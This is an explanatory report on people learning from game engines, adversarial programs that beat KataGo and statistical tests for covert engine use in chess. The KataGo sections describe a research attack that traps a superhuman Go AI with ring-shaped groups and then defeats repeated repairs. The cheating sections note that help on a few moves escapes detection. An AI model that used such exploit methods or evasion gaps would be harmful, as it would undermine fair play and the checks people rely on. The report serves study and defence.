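### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

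An engine used as a practice partner shows a player good moves without explaining them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not already have, and then to teach people those ideas.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, which a vector v can represent. For each idea they solved a problem of the form

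minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to conditions that define the idea

Keeping the sum small pushes most of the vector's entries to zero, so the vector represents one idea and little else. The conditions could apply to a single position or to a sequence of moves from AlphaZero's search, so the method could find plans as well as features of a position.

The researchers used two tests to remove most of the unhelpful ideas. They kept an idea only if another program that lacked it did better at a task after learning it, and only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They turned the remaining ideas into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters.

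All four players found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its play. In one example, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. Many of AlphaZero's ideas combined familiar principles in ways that traditional teaching discourages. Schut and colleagues suspect that people acquire fixed habits about which principle suits which position, and that AlphaZero never did.

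The researchers tested only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Players could also match AlphaZero's moves by imitation. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood the plans, but a harder test would include similar-looking positions where AlphaZero's idea fails, because a player who had only learned to imitate would retreat the queen there too.

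### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players began training with neural-network programs soon after AlphaGo's win in 2016. A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues compared the quality and novelty of professionals' decisions before and after AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) summarises such research, which links exposure to AI with better moves and more new ones, but also with convergence on fewer patterns. Professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then settled.

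Players could be making better and newer moves because they understand the game better or because they are copying an engine. A move that no professional had played before may be one that every professional's computer now recommends. If researchers also use an engine to judge quality, a player who copies engine moves will appear to have improved.

Cerioli and colleagues looked beyond the openings and measured how much the fights in different parts of the board depended on one another. They used KataGo, a free Go program, to estimate who would end up controlling each point. They then added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how the estimates changed, and repeated this many times. Two areas counted as strongly linked if their estimates tended to shift together, especially if they were close to each other. The researchers then calculated the largest eigenvalue of the network of links,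 which is high when many areas are strongly linked at once. They called this number "strategic tension" and added it up over the first 200 moves of a game.

They applied the measure to professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension stayed fairly level through 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–19 and settled above its old level. Professionals had moved closer to the way engines play. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Memorised openings can't explain all of it either, since the difference between older and newer games persists well into the middle of the game, when players have to find their own moves.

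The timing fits less well with the claim that players learned this from AI, because the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but Althöfer still rated that program a strong amateur in 2014–15, so professionals would have had little to learn from it in 2008. Some other influence probably started the trend and may have continued to drive it after 2016.

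The professionals also handled the new positions less well than engines do. In balanced games, their error rate rose steadily through the late middle game as fights accumulated, while the engines' stayed low. Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners can end up copying a program's output and leaving the reasoning to it.

The chess players, the grandmasters and the Go professionals all had to choose their moves without an engine, so they had retained something from their training. That doesn't show that they could explain an engine's move or tell when it was wrong, which few researchers have studied. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that chess research has focused on how players assess positions and select moves, and much less on explanation or on how well players judge their own confidence and errors.

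### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Many Go players, including professionals, have used KataGo for practice and analysis since its release in 2019. For about three years, apparently none of them exploited a weakness that lets a beginner-level program beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training an adversarial program solely to defeat KataGo.

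In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty comes off the board.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not read the network's weights. The adversary started with random moves and would have lost every game to the full program, so the researchers first matched it with early versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they matched it with a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

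The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed when it estimated that it was about 135 points ahead. The strict computer rules it was using gave no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost by about 86 points. This adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing until the result was safe, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games.

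They repeated the training against the corrected program. This time the adversary's training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a weakness in how KataGo judges the board. The table shows its results against KataGo without the restriction on passing. A visit is one step of KataGo's search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
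|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits would take more than an hour a move on a fast home computer.

The adversary played Go badly. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, who was new to Go, also beat it. It therefore beat KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo's play, not through general skill.

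### Why a person can see the danger

The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring around them. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a wall around the ring, which starts to run out of liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring easily by capturing the stones inside, which also have few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

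In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary set up the inner stones from move 20 and began surrounding KataGo's ring of stones on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, until move 189. In most such games, its estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the last move.

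A person can check a group's safety by tracing its stones and counting the empty points beside it, whatever its shape. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo's network estimates safety from patterns in its training data, where rings of this kind were very rare. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that it had learned a local way of judging safety that fails on these larger shapes.

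The researchers confirmed that the ring itself causes the error. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so the ring was no longer closed. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

Search can compensate for a poor evaluation by playing the position forward until the capture appears, but the adversary learned to create positions where the capture was further away. When KataGo used a modest amount of search, its fatal mistake came about six moves before the fastest possible capture, on average. When it used ten million visits, the gap was about eight moves. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

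Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the program then ranked highest on the same public server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

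Pelrine's games are stronger evidence of learning from a machine than the grandmasters' puzzle scores. Pelrine applied an idea in whole games, against opponents whose replies differed, rather than copying a sequence of moves.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

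Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined whether a more thorough repair would last. They tested later versions of KataGo, which had continued the special training, and two repairs of their own, training a new adversary against each. The table gives the results when the defending program used 65,536 visits a move, and the total computing used to train each adversary, including the computing for the older adversary it started from.

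| Defending program | Won by the new adversary | Adversary's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| New program with a different type of network | 78% | 467% |

In the nine-round repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a little search, each new version of KataGo won most of its games against earlier adversaries, but it then lost to adversaries that varied the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it. A person would find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule that protects against all of them.

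The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. If that local processing were to blame, a transformer should have avoided the problem, because it can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it was just as easy to trap. Without any practice against it, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that neither side would create.

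They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture a stone back but could not, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Pelrine also had more trouble attacking by hand. One of the new ring attacks took more than 20 attempts to work against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, although another succeeded on the third attempt at 4,096. The two-stone trick worked only when KataGo did almost no search.

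The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show how vulnerable the 2026 versions are. Beating every known adversary would not settle the question for a current version, because the repaired versions could do that, or come close, and still lost to new adversaries.

### Searching for errors and watching for them

KataGo is far better than any person on average but still makes errors that a beginner could correct. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose calling a program "human-robust" if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The improvement has to be deliberate because beginners often capture stones that are already harmless, which can save them from a trap they never noticed. None of the programs met this standard, since an amateur can defend against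 the attacks practically every time.

In this definition, however, an all-knowing observer decides when the person takes over. A real supervisor would have to pick the moment without help from KataGo's own estimates, which showed an almost certain win. A person who watched ordinary games would also have had little to notice, because rings of this kind seldom occur in them and the opponent is not trying to exploit one.

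Finding the weakness took trial and error on a scale no player could match. The adversary needed nearly 500 million training steps before it could regularly beat KataGo playing with search. Training also produced other attacks, including one that surrounded a large group with many single stones and worked only when KataGo did not search. The researchers had to close the passing loophole before training found anything more serious. People then worked out why the successful attack worked, recognised it in its different forms and described it simply enough for novices to defend against it, none of which the adversary could do.

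Once people know about the trap, they can supervise KataGo much more easily. They can count the liberties whenever KataGo's stones form a ring around enemy stones, and otherwise leave its moves alone. Because they would rarely object, they would spoil few good moves, so overriding KataGo could improve its results even though it is far stronger than they are. This would gain almost nothing against ordinary opponents, but it could turn most losses into wins against someone using the trap.

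That advantage applies only to errors that somebody has already found. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so a similar search might find fewer errors in other games.

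## Statistical tests for engine help

Engines are now so strong that secret help from one can decide almost any game. Even if a player hides the device, officials can analyse the moves long afterwards, without having searched or watched anyone. FIDE, the world chess federation, has approved one statistical method for doing this, created by Kenneth Regan, the University at Buffalo computer scientist who compared freestyle teams with unaided engines.

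### Why a fixed percentage does not work

The obvious test is to count how often a player chose the engine's top move. In 2006 the manager of one world championship contender published such a count as evidence against the other. Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* lists what nobody knew at the time, including how long the engine had searched, how many of the moves were forced and how often top grandmasters normally matched the engine. Regan began his work in autumn 2006.

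The rate at which honest players match an engine's moves varies less with strength than one might expect. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) puts the expected rate against Stockfish 16 at 39% for a player rated 1400, about 50% at 2100 and 61% at 2800. A rule that punished everyone above 70% would not catch a club player who suddenly matched 65%, even though the best players in the world normally match less than that.

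How often a player matches the engine also depends on the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, yet Tal matched 61.6% of the engine's choices, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov 49.9%, the lowest. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan (2013) reports that his model predicted 56.8% for Tal and 51.0% for Karpov in the positions they reached, a gap about half the size of the actual one. Another grandmaster matched 69.1% in a 2012 tournament but scored only 3.5 points out of nine.

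### From evaluations to probabilities

Regan's model estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. An engine first evaluates all the moves. The loss δ of a move is the difference between its value and that of the best move, in pawns. In the basic form of the model, the probability of move i is

p_i = p_1 · exp(−(δ_i/s)^c)

where p_1 is the probability of the best move. Since all the probabilities must add up to one, the losses determine p_1 as well.

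The two other numbers describe the player. The sensitivity s measures how well the player notices small differences between moves (lower is better), and the consistency c measures how well the player avoids large mistakes (higher is better). Regan fits both to the games of players at each rating level. Goldowsky gives s = 0.154 and c = 0.455 for a rating of 1900, and s = 0.082 and c = 0.515 for 2700. These values are illustrative, because they change with the engine and with the scaling of the losses.

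Suppose the player rated 2700 has only four legal moves, which lose 0, 0.10, 0.40 and 1.50 pawns. For the second move, (0.10/0.082)^0.515 is about 1.11, and exp(−1.11) is about 0.33, so it is about a third as likely as the best move. The same calculation gives 1 for the best move, 0.104 for the third and 0.011 for the fourth. The four figures add up to 1.446, so the best move has a probability of 1/1.446, or 69.2%.

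| Loss in pawns | Player rated 1900 | Player rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.10 | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| 0.40 | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| 1.50 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

An 800-point difference in rating changes the chance of finding the best move by only 11 percentage points, so a single move provides almost no evidence of who played it.

The basic form predicts far too few second-best and third-best moves, as Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, reports. The version he uses raises p_1 to a power instead of multiplying it:

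p_i = p_1^r, where r = exp((δ_i/s)^c)

With the same values of s and c, the player rated 2700 now chooses the second move 30% of the time instead of 23%. Regan warns that this version is harder to keep stable and needs careful settings.

The current model also uses how evaluations change as the engine searches deeper. People are more likely to play a bad move if it looks good at first. In about 15% of positions, the model rates an inferior move as the most likely choice, which improves its predictions by two or three percentage points.

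### From probabilities to a z-score

Adding up the probabilities of the best move over all the positions gives the expected number of matches. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, set out the resulting score as

z = (observed matches − expected matches) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of the best move in each position. The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of matches if the decisions are independent.

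Suppose the player rated 1900 faces 200 positions like the one in the example. The expected number of matches is 200 × 0.584, or about 117, and the standard deviation is about 7. If the player matches 138 times, as a player rated 2700 would on average, the z-score is about 3. Honest players reach a z-score of 3 about once in 740 performances, so by this measure, even playing 200 moves at a level 800 points above one's rating is not conclusive evidence of engine help.

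The calculation also shows why the test must discount obvious moves. Suppose that in 80 of the 200 positions one move is forced in practice, because each of the three alternatives loses five pawns. The player rated 1900 will find a forced move about 98% of the time. The expected number of matches rises to about 148, so a 74% match rate is average for this player. If none of the moves were forced, the same match rate would give a z-score of about 4.5.

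Regan runs two further tests, because match counts don't distinguish a tiny slip from a blunder. The first also counts as a match any move the engine rates equal to its first choice, since 8–10% of positions have more than one best move. The second compares the total loss from the player's moves with the loss the model predicts. It scales the losses, because players make 60–90% more errors when half a pawn ahead or behind than when the game is level. The official z-score combines all three tests.

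Consecutive moves are not independent because they often belong to one plan, so the simple formula makes high scores look rarer than they are. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lowers z-scores by 10–15% to allow for this. The score of 3 in the example would become about 2.6 to 2.7.

Regan checks the adjustment in millions of trials with what he calls "Frankenstein players", imaginary competitors whose games he draws at random from his training data, mostly in sets of 4, 9 or 16. If these games are honest and the model is right, the scores should follow the bell curve, and he reports that they do at every rating level.

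The trials are good evidence that the test rarely flags players whose ratings are accurate, but weaker evidence that it rarely flags underrated players. A performance assembled from several people's games averages out the errors in their ratings, whereas an underrated player is stronger than expected in every game. The trials also don't measure how many cheaters the test catches, and Regan notes that a test can be safe for honest players without being sensitive to cheating.

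### The performance rating

Regan also uses the model in reverse to calculate an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). He finds the values of s and c that best fit the player's moves, then looks up the rating at which those values are typical. For the z-score, he instead takes s and c from the player's official rating and measures how surprising the moves are.

The result is easy to understand but imprecise. Karpov's 18 games at Montreal give an IPR of 2625, plus or minus 155, and Tal's give 2730, plus or minus 185. Their official ratings were 2705 and 2615. The margins of error are too wide to tell which of them played better, let alone whether either had help. Regan told Goldowsky that the IPR "does not have forensic standing".

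An IPR also depends on which moves are included. In the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, the players' overall IPR was close to their average rating of 2627. Their IPR was well over 3000 on moves they made within five seconds, presumably because those moves were easy, but only about 2200 on moves that took at least ten minutes. An honest grandmaster could therefore look like an engine if the IPR covered only their best moves, picked out after the game.

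### What a high score means

An honest player gets a z-score of 4 or more by chance in about one in 31,574 performances. The probability that a player with such a score is honest is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many players cheat. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article from an economics consultancy, confuses the two when it describes a z-score of 4.5 as a 1-in-300,000 probability that the player had no assistance.

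Let b be the share of players who cheat, t the share of cheats who reach the threshold and f the share of honest players who do. The probability that a flagged player cheated is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

If 100,000 players are tested with a threshold of 4, about three honest players will reach it. This example assumes that half of all cheats also reach it. If one player in 1,000 cheats, the test flags 50 of the 100 cheats, and a flagged player has a 94% chance (50/53) of being guilty. If one in 10,000 cheats, the test flags five of the ten cheats, and the chance falls to 61%. The table gives the results for other thresholds, still assuming that half of the cheats reach each one.

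| Share who cheat | z of 3 or more | z of 4 or more | z of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 88% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 61% | 99.4% |

Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. His estimates rest partly on his own test results, so they could miss people who cheat too rarely for the test to detect. If there are many such people, the overall share of cheaters is higher, but they would seldom reach the test's threshold, so the number of guilty players it flags would rise only slightly.

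Chance also produces outliers every year. Regan counts about 100,000 performances a year in events that preserve at least some of the games. About three honest performances a year should reach a z-score of 4, and one should reach 5 about every 35 years. Regan's *Littlewood's Law* (2013) compares these performances to the shiniest marble in a bag spilled on a white carpet, because people notice them at once. The base-rate formula already allows for the number of honest players, so dividing the odds by the number of performances would count those players twice.

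The formula does not account for an accuser choosing which games to test after seeing them. A nine-round tournament contains 45 runs of consecutive games, counting single games and the whole event. A score that an honest player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching in a run chosen beforehand could therefore turn up in as many as 1 in 22 of that player's tournaments.

### Thresholds for suspicion and proof

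In 2013 Regan proposed three uses for the statistics: as a hint to arbiters during a tournament, as support for other evidence of cheating and, at a much higher threshold, as proof on their own. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the thresholds for the second and third uses. The hint comes from a quicker screening test, which scores every player on a scale where 50 is average for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5.

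| Use | Score | Frequency among honest players |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to arbiters | 60 to 70 in screening | 1 in 44 to about 1 in 30,000 |
| Support for other evidence | z = 2.50 | 1 in 161 |
| Proof on its own, online | z = 4.25 | 1 in about 94,000 |
| Proof on its own, in person | z = 5.00 | 1 in about 3.5 million |

Screening can give results within an hour of the end of a round, but it does not account for how difficult the positions were. Regan tells arbiters they may dismiss a complaint if the score is under 60 and there is no specific evidence. At 65 they can watch the player and the spectators more closely, and above 70 they can ask for the full test, which takes hours of computing per game. The full test usually shows that the player had unusually clear-cut positions, and the score drops, often into the normal range. In 2023, screening gave a score of 75 to a player rated in the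 1400s who had won only 4 points out of 9.

Screening also corrects a bias in players' own checks. An engine's top-ranked move changes during a search, so a suspicious opponent watching the analysis may count a match if the played move ranks first at any point. The screening test fixes the length of the search and, by default, includes every move from 9 to 60.

A z-score of 2.50 can be strong evidence when combined with other evidence that makes cheating more likely to begin with. If finding a phone on a player puts the chance of cheating at 50%, and half of cheats reach 2.50, such a score raises that chance to about 99%. The other evidence has to be relevant and independent of the moves. Regan contrasts a hidden phone with green sneakers, which are also rare at chess tournaments but have nothing to do with cheating. Strong play doesn't count as other evidence because the z-score already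 measures it.

If a test result exceeds the thresholds for proof, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to rebut this. The FIDE Ethics Commission had already relied on Regan's model in two cases from 2015 and 2016. These were the first cases in which it considered such statistics, and it found them decisive. The standard of proof in these cases is "comfortable satisfaction", a term from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence.

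FIDE says that a score of 4.25 online gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. That is too high unless nearly all cheats reach that score. If 1% of players cheat, a group of 100,000 contains 1,000 cheats and about one honest player who reaches 4.25. If only a tenth of the cheats reach it, the odds are about 100 to 1, at the bottom of Regan's range. Regan argues that the odds stay the same because a less sensitive test would also flag fewer brilliant honest players. But his calibration fixes how often honest players reach the threshold, so a less sensitive test would flag fewer cheats and just as many honest players.

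### Ratings that lag behind

The z-score compares a player's moves with what their rating predicts, so an outdated rating can make honest play look suspicious. This most often affects children who improve quickly. During the pandemic, official ratings did not change for many months while young players kept training, and Regan says estimating their real strength has been his main scientific task since then.

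By the same formula, with Goldowsky's values, a player of 2300 strength finds the best move 62.7% of the time. Suppose a junior plays at that strength but still has an official rating of 1900. Over 200 such positions, the junior will match about 125 times instead of the 117 expected from the official rating, for an average z-score of about 1.25. The chance of reaching a z-score of 4 rises from 1 in 31,574 to about 1 in 400. More games make the problem worse, because the bias grows faster than the random variation. Over 800 positions, the average z-score is 2.5, which is enough to support an accusation.

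Regan corrects young players' outdated ratings with a formula that estimates how much they have improved since their last reliable rating. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) calls it a "back of the envelope" formula and says it held up for two years with one small revision for preteens. In October 2022 he also limited the predicted gains above 2000. He lacked comprehensive studies of how young players' ratings normally grow, which would have given the formula a firmer basis. Because the correction is an average, it still underrates exceptional juniors, who are the most likely to attract suspicion.

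A study of older games raises a wider doubt about false positives. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), whose work Oxera summarises, analysed 120,000 games from before 2005 and found that Regan's method would have put at least 92 players under suspicion. Oxera treats them all as honest because strong engines were not generally available. That reason is doubtful for the last few years of the period, and Goldowsky lists an amateur whose win in a 1999 German open raised strong suspicions of engine use. Still, the sample is very unlikely to include 92 such cases.

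The number is also far too large to be chance at the threshold of 4.5 Oxera describes. Even if each game counted as two separate performances, the sample should contain fewer than one honest score that high. Either the study applied a looser standard than Regan does, or some honest players' scores depart widely from the bell curve. Oxera does not say which, so the figure justifies testing the method independently but can't be used as an estimate of its error rate.

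### When help is occasional

All these tests work best against players who use an engine for much of the game. A player would have found many of the engine's moves anyway, so help on one move adds, on average, less than one match to the total. In the example, it adds about 0.4, while chance alone changes the total by about 7. The effect of help on a small share of moves therefore can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between performances.

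Such help can still be valuable, particularly to a strong player. Former world champion Viswanathan Anand estimated that one yes-or-no answer at a critical moment in each game would be worth 150 rating points, and Regan agreed in a comment under *Cheating at Chess* (2022). By the Elo formula, a 150-point gain would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 70%. Regan had earlier told Goldowsky that his regular methods could almost never catch a single isolated move.

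He suggested testing only the critical moves, since even a few matches with the engine can be significant where several moves look equally good. The analyst has to choose the critical moves by a rule that ignores whether the player matched the engine, to avoid selecting evidence that fits the accusation. He also proposed a kind of police line-up, in which the arbiter tells him how many moves are under suspicion and he tries to identify them. These ideas were untested when Goldowsky interviewed him.

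Turk and Polson used a different test to measure the effect of occasional help in simulated games of 40 moves. Over 40 games, the test caught every simulated player who had help on half the moves and 79% of those who had it on 30%, but almost none who had it on only a few. They conclude that passing the test does not show that a player is innocent. Similarly, a low z-score on FIDE's test can refute the claim that somebody played like an engine throughout a tournament, but not the claim that they had help once or twice.

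### Testing the same player repeatedly

The more events officials check, the more likely an honest player is to get a high score by chance. A professional may play 25 events a year. At that rate, about 3% of honest professionals would reach a fixed threshold of 3 at least once a year, although the chance in each event is only 1 in 741.

Turk and Polson designed their test to avoid this. It converts each game into a number, above 1 if the game looks unusual for an honest player and below 1 if it looks normal, and multiplies the numbers together as the games arrive. They choose the conversion so that the number averages no more than 1 for an honest player. By Ville's inequality, the product will then reach 100 at any point for at most 1% of honest players, however often officials check it. In one simulated case, two very unusual games contributed most of the evidence, and the product passed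 100 after the tenth game.

The test uses the order of the moves as well as their total quality. It measures whether a player's accuracy rises when positions become difficult, since honest players normally do worse in such positions. None of 400 simulated honest players triggered an alarm in 60 games. The test caught 98% of players with heavy assistance, usually after about 14 games, but only 46% with moderate assistance and 2.5% with mild assistance.

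These results come entirely from simulated players, whom Turk and Polson programmed to show the pattern only when they had help. Honest human players might show it too, for example if they concentrate harder when a position becomes dangerous. Trials on real games with known cases of assistance would be a stronger test.

The guarantee also applies to one player at a time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an organiser monitoring 100,000 honest players could accuse up to 1,000 of them. To match the protection that FIDE's threshold gives in a single in-person test, the product would have to reach about 3.5 million instead of 100. By the paper's formula for detection speed, a heavily assisted player would then need about 48 games to reach the limit instead of 15. The test would still have an advantage over the ordinary z-score, because its protection would cover the player's whole career.

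### What online platforms add

Websites have much more to go on than the moves. Regan notes that they record clicks, the time taken for each move and changes of window during a game. If the moves and the behaviour produce two independent z-scores with equal weight, the combined score is

z = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Two scores of 3.5, neither enough for proof, combine to 4.95, which an honest player would reach about once in 2.7 million performances. The calculation fails if the scores are related, as when a player who has memorised a long opening plays it both quickly and accurately. Regan had not added move times to his model by October 2024, partly because many records of in-person games lack them.

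Chess.com has a fair-play team of about 30 people and analysed about 20 million games a day in early 2025, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. It also finds cases through opponents' reports, which almost always trigger an automatic review of some features of the reported player's games, according to the March *Fair Play Update* (2026). Since September 2025 it has required everyone in its prize events to use Proctor, its monitoring software, which it was still preparing when it published the August *Fair Play Update* (2025). The figures in the table come from these pages, the January *Fair Play Update* (2026) and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), the company's report for June.

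| Period | Accounts closed for fair-play violations | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025, monthly average | About 105,000 | About 11 |
| August 2025 | 123,000 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,000 | 18 |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 |

The rise does not prove that cheating became more common, because the site also gained users and, as it reported in August 2025, better detection of new accounts had slightly increased closures. *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*, by TarjeiJS, puts closures at 0.3% of active users a month. The share was 0.52% in January 2026. These percentages include only detected cheating and may count one person several times, since people can open new accounts.

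Chess.com's appeals provide the closest thing to a published error rate. In the first three months of 2025, the company closed 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. If those were the only mistakes, one closure in 5,600 was wrong. The true rate could be much higher, since Chess.com ruled on appeals against its own decisions and nine out of ten users who lost an account did not appeal, perhaps because they were guilty or thought it pointless.

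Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. Regan prefers to require 99.5% confidence for a verdict. With ten cases a year, as in official chess, that means one wrong verdict every 20 years. If Chess.com were right in 99.5% of its closures, it would have closed about 740 honest accounts in June 2026.

Lichess relies partly on learned classifiers and has published the code of one, a neural network called Irwin. Such programs learn what assisted play looks like from past cases instead of following a formula like Regan's, so they need reliable examples, which are hard to obtain. In a 2021 study that Oxera describes, Patria and colleagues trained neural networks on 5,000 Lichess games, and the networks classified only 52–57% of new games correctly. Many of the labels may have been wrong, because the researchers assumed that anyone Lichess had banned for cheating had cheated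 in the game being labelled. The result is weak evidence about the platforms' own systems, which can draw on far more games and on behavioural data.

Researchers who use public games to study human play also depend on the platforms to remove cheaters. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining engine search with a model of human moves, found 1,777 accounts in its Lichess data that Lichess had marked for violating its terms and 1,127 that were openly registered as bots. Together they made up 59–77% of an unfiltered sample rated between 2900 and 3000, and 76–98% of the samples above 3000. A base rate for the whole site would be badly misleading at that level, even with the bots removed.

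Regan has given up some sensitivity to keep his model explainable, and he considers neural networks too prone to error on unusual inputs. A website can ban someone based on a secret classifier, but FIDE expects an accused player to rebut the statistics. That is possible only if the player can find out how the expected moves were calculated and argue that the rating or the choice of games was wrong.

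## Cases of covert engine use and false accusation

Chess officials have seldom proved engine use at an in-person event from the moves alone. In the best-known cases they had a phone, a message or a confession, and statistical analysis of the moves added little. The table compares four chess cases with two from Go.

| Player | What raised suspicion | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Feller, chess, 2010 | A text message on an accomplice's phone | Text messages | Banned for two years and nine months |
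| Gaioz Nigalidze, chess, 2015 | Repeated visits to one toilet cubicle | A hidden device analysing his game | Banned for three years, title revoked |
| Igors Rausis, chess, 2019 | A steep rise in rating in his fifties | A phone and a confession | Banned for six years, title revoked |
| Kirill Shevchenko, chess, 2024 | Opponents' complaints and a phone in a toilet | The phone and a confession | Banned for three years, one of them suspended; title revoked |
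| Kim Eun-ji, Go, 2020 | Moves that resembled a program's | A confession | Suspended for a year |
| Carlo Metta, Go, 2018 | Moves that resembled a program's | The resemblance alone | Cleared on appeal |

### Phones, messages and confessions

Feller, a 19-year-old French grandmaster, won a gold medal for his result on the fifth board at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, the main tournament for national teams. The French federation then accused him of receiving engine moves through two accomplices. By the federation's account, Cyril Marzolo followed the games online from France, ran an engine and sent its moves in text messages, disguised as phone numbers. Arnaud Hauchard, the team's coach, then passed them on by standing behind tables in the playing hall that represented squares of the board. A federation official discovered the scheme after seeing a message on Marzolo's phone urging him to send moves.

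Feller denied the accusation. FIDE banned him in 2012, and in 2019 a French criminal court gave him a suspended prison sentence. If the federation's account is right, Feller carried no device, so searching him during a game would have found nothing.

Nigalidze, twice champion of Georgia, cheated alone. At the 2015 Dubai Open his opponent, the Armenian grandmaster Tigran L. Petrosian, noticed that he kept leaving for the toilet and always chose the same cubicle. Arbiters searched it and found a device wrapped in toilet paper. The device was running an engine to analyse the game in progress and was logged in to a social media account in Nigalidze's name. FIDE later treated his punishment as the standard for a grandmaster's first offence.

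Rausis attracted suspicion for years before anyone had proof. He was 58 and had raised his rating to almost 2700, according to the Chess.com report *GM Igors Rausis Under Cheating Investigation*. At a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, somebody found a phone in a toilet he had just used, and he signed a declaration that the phone was his.

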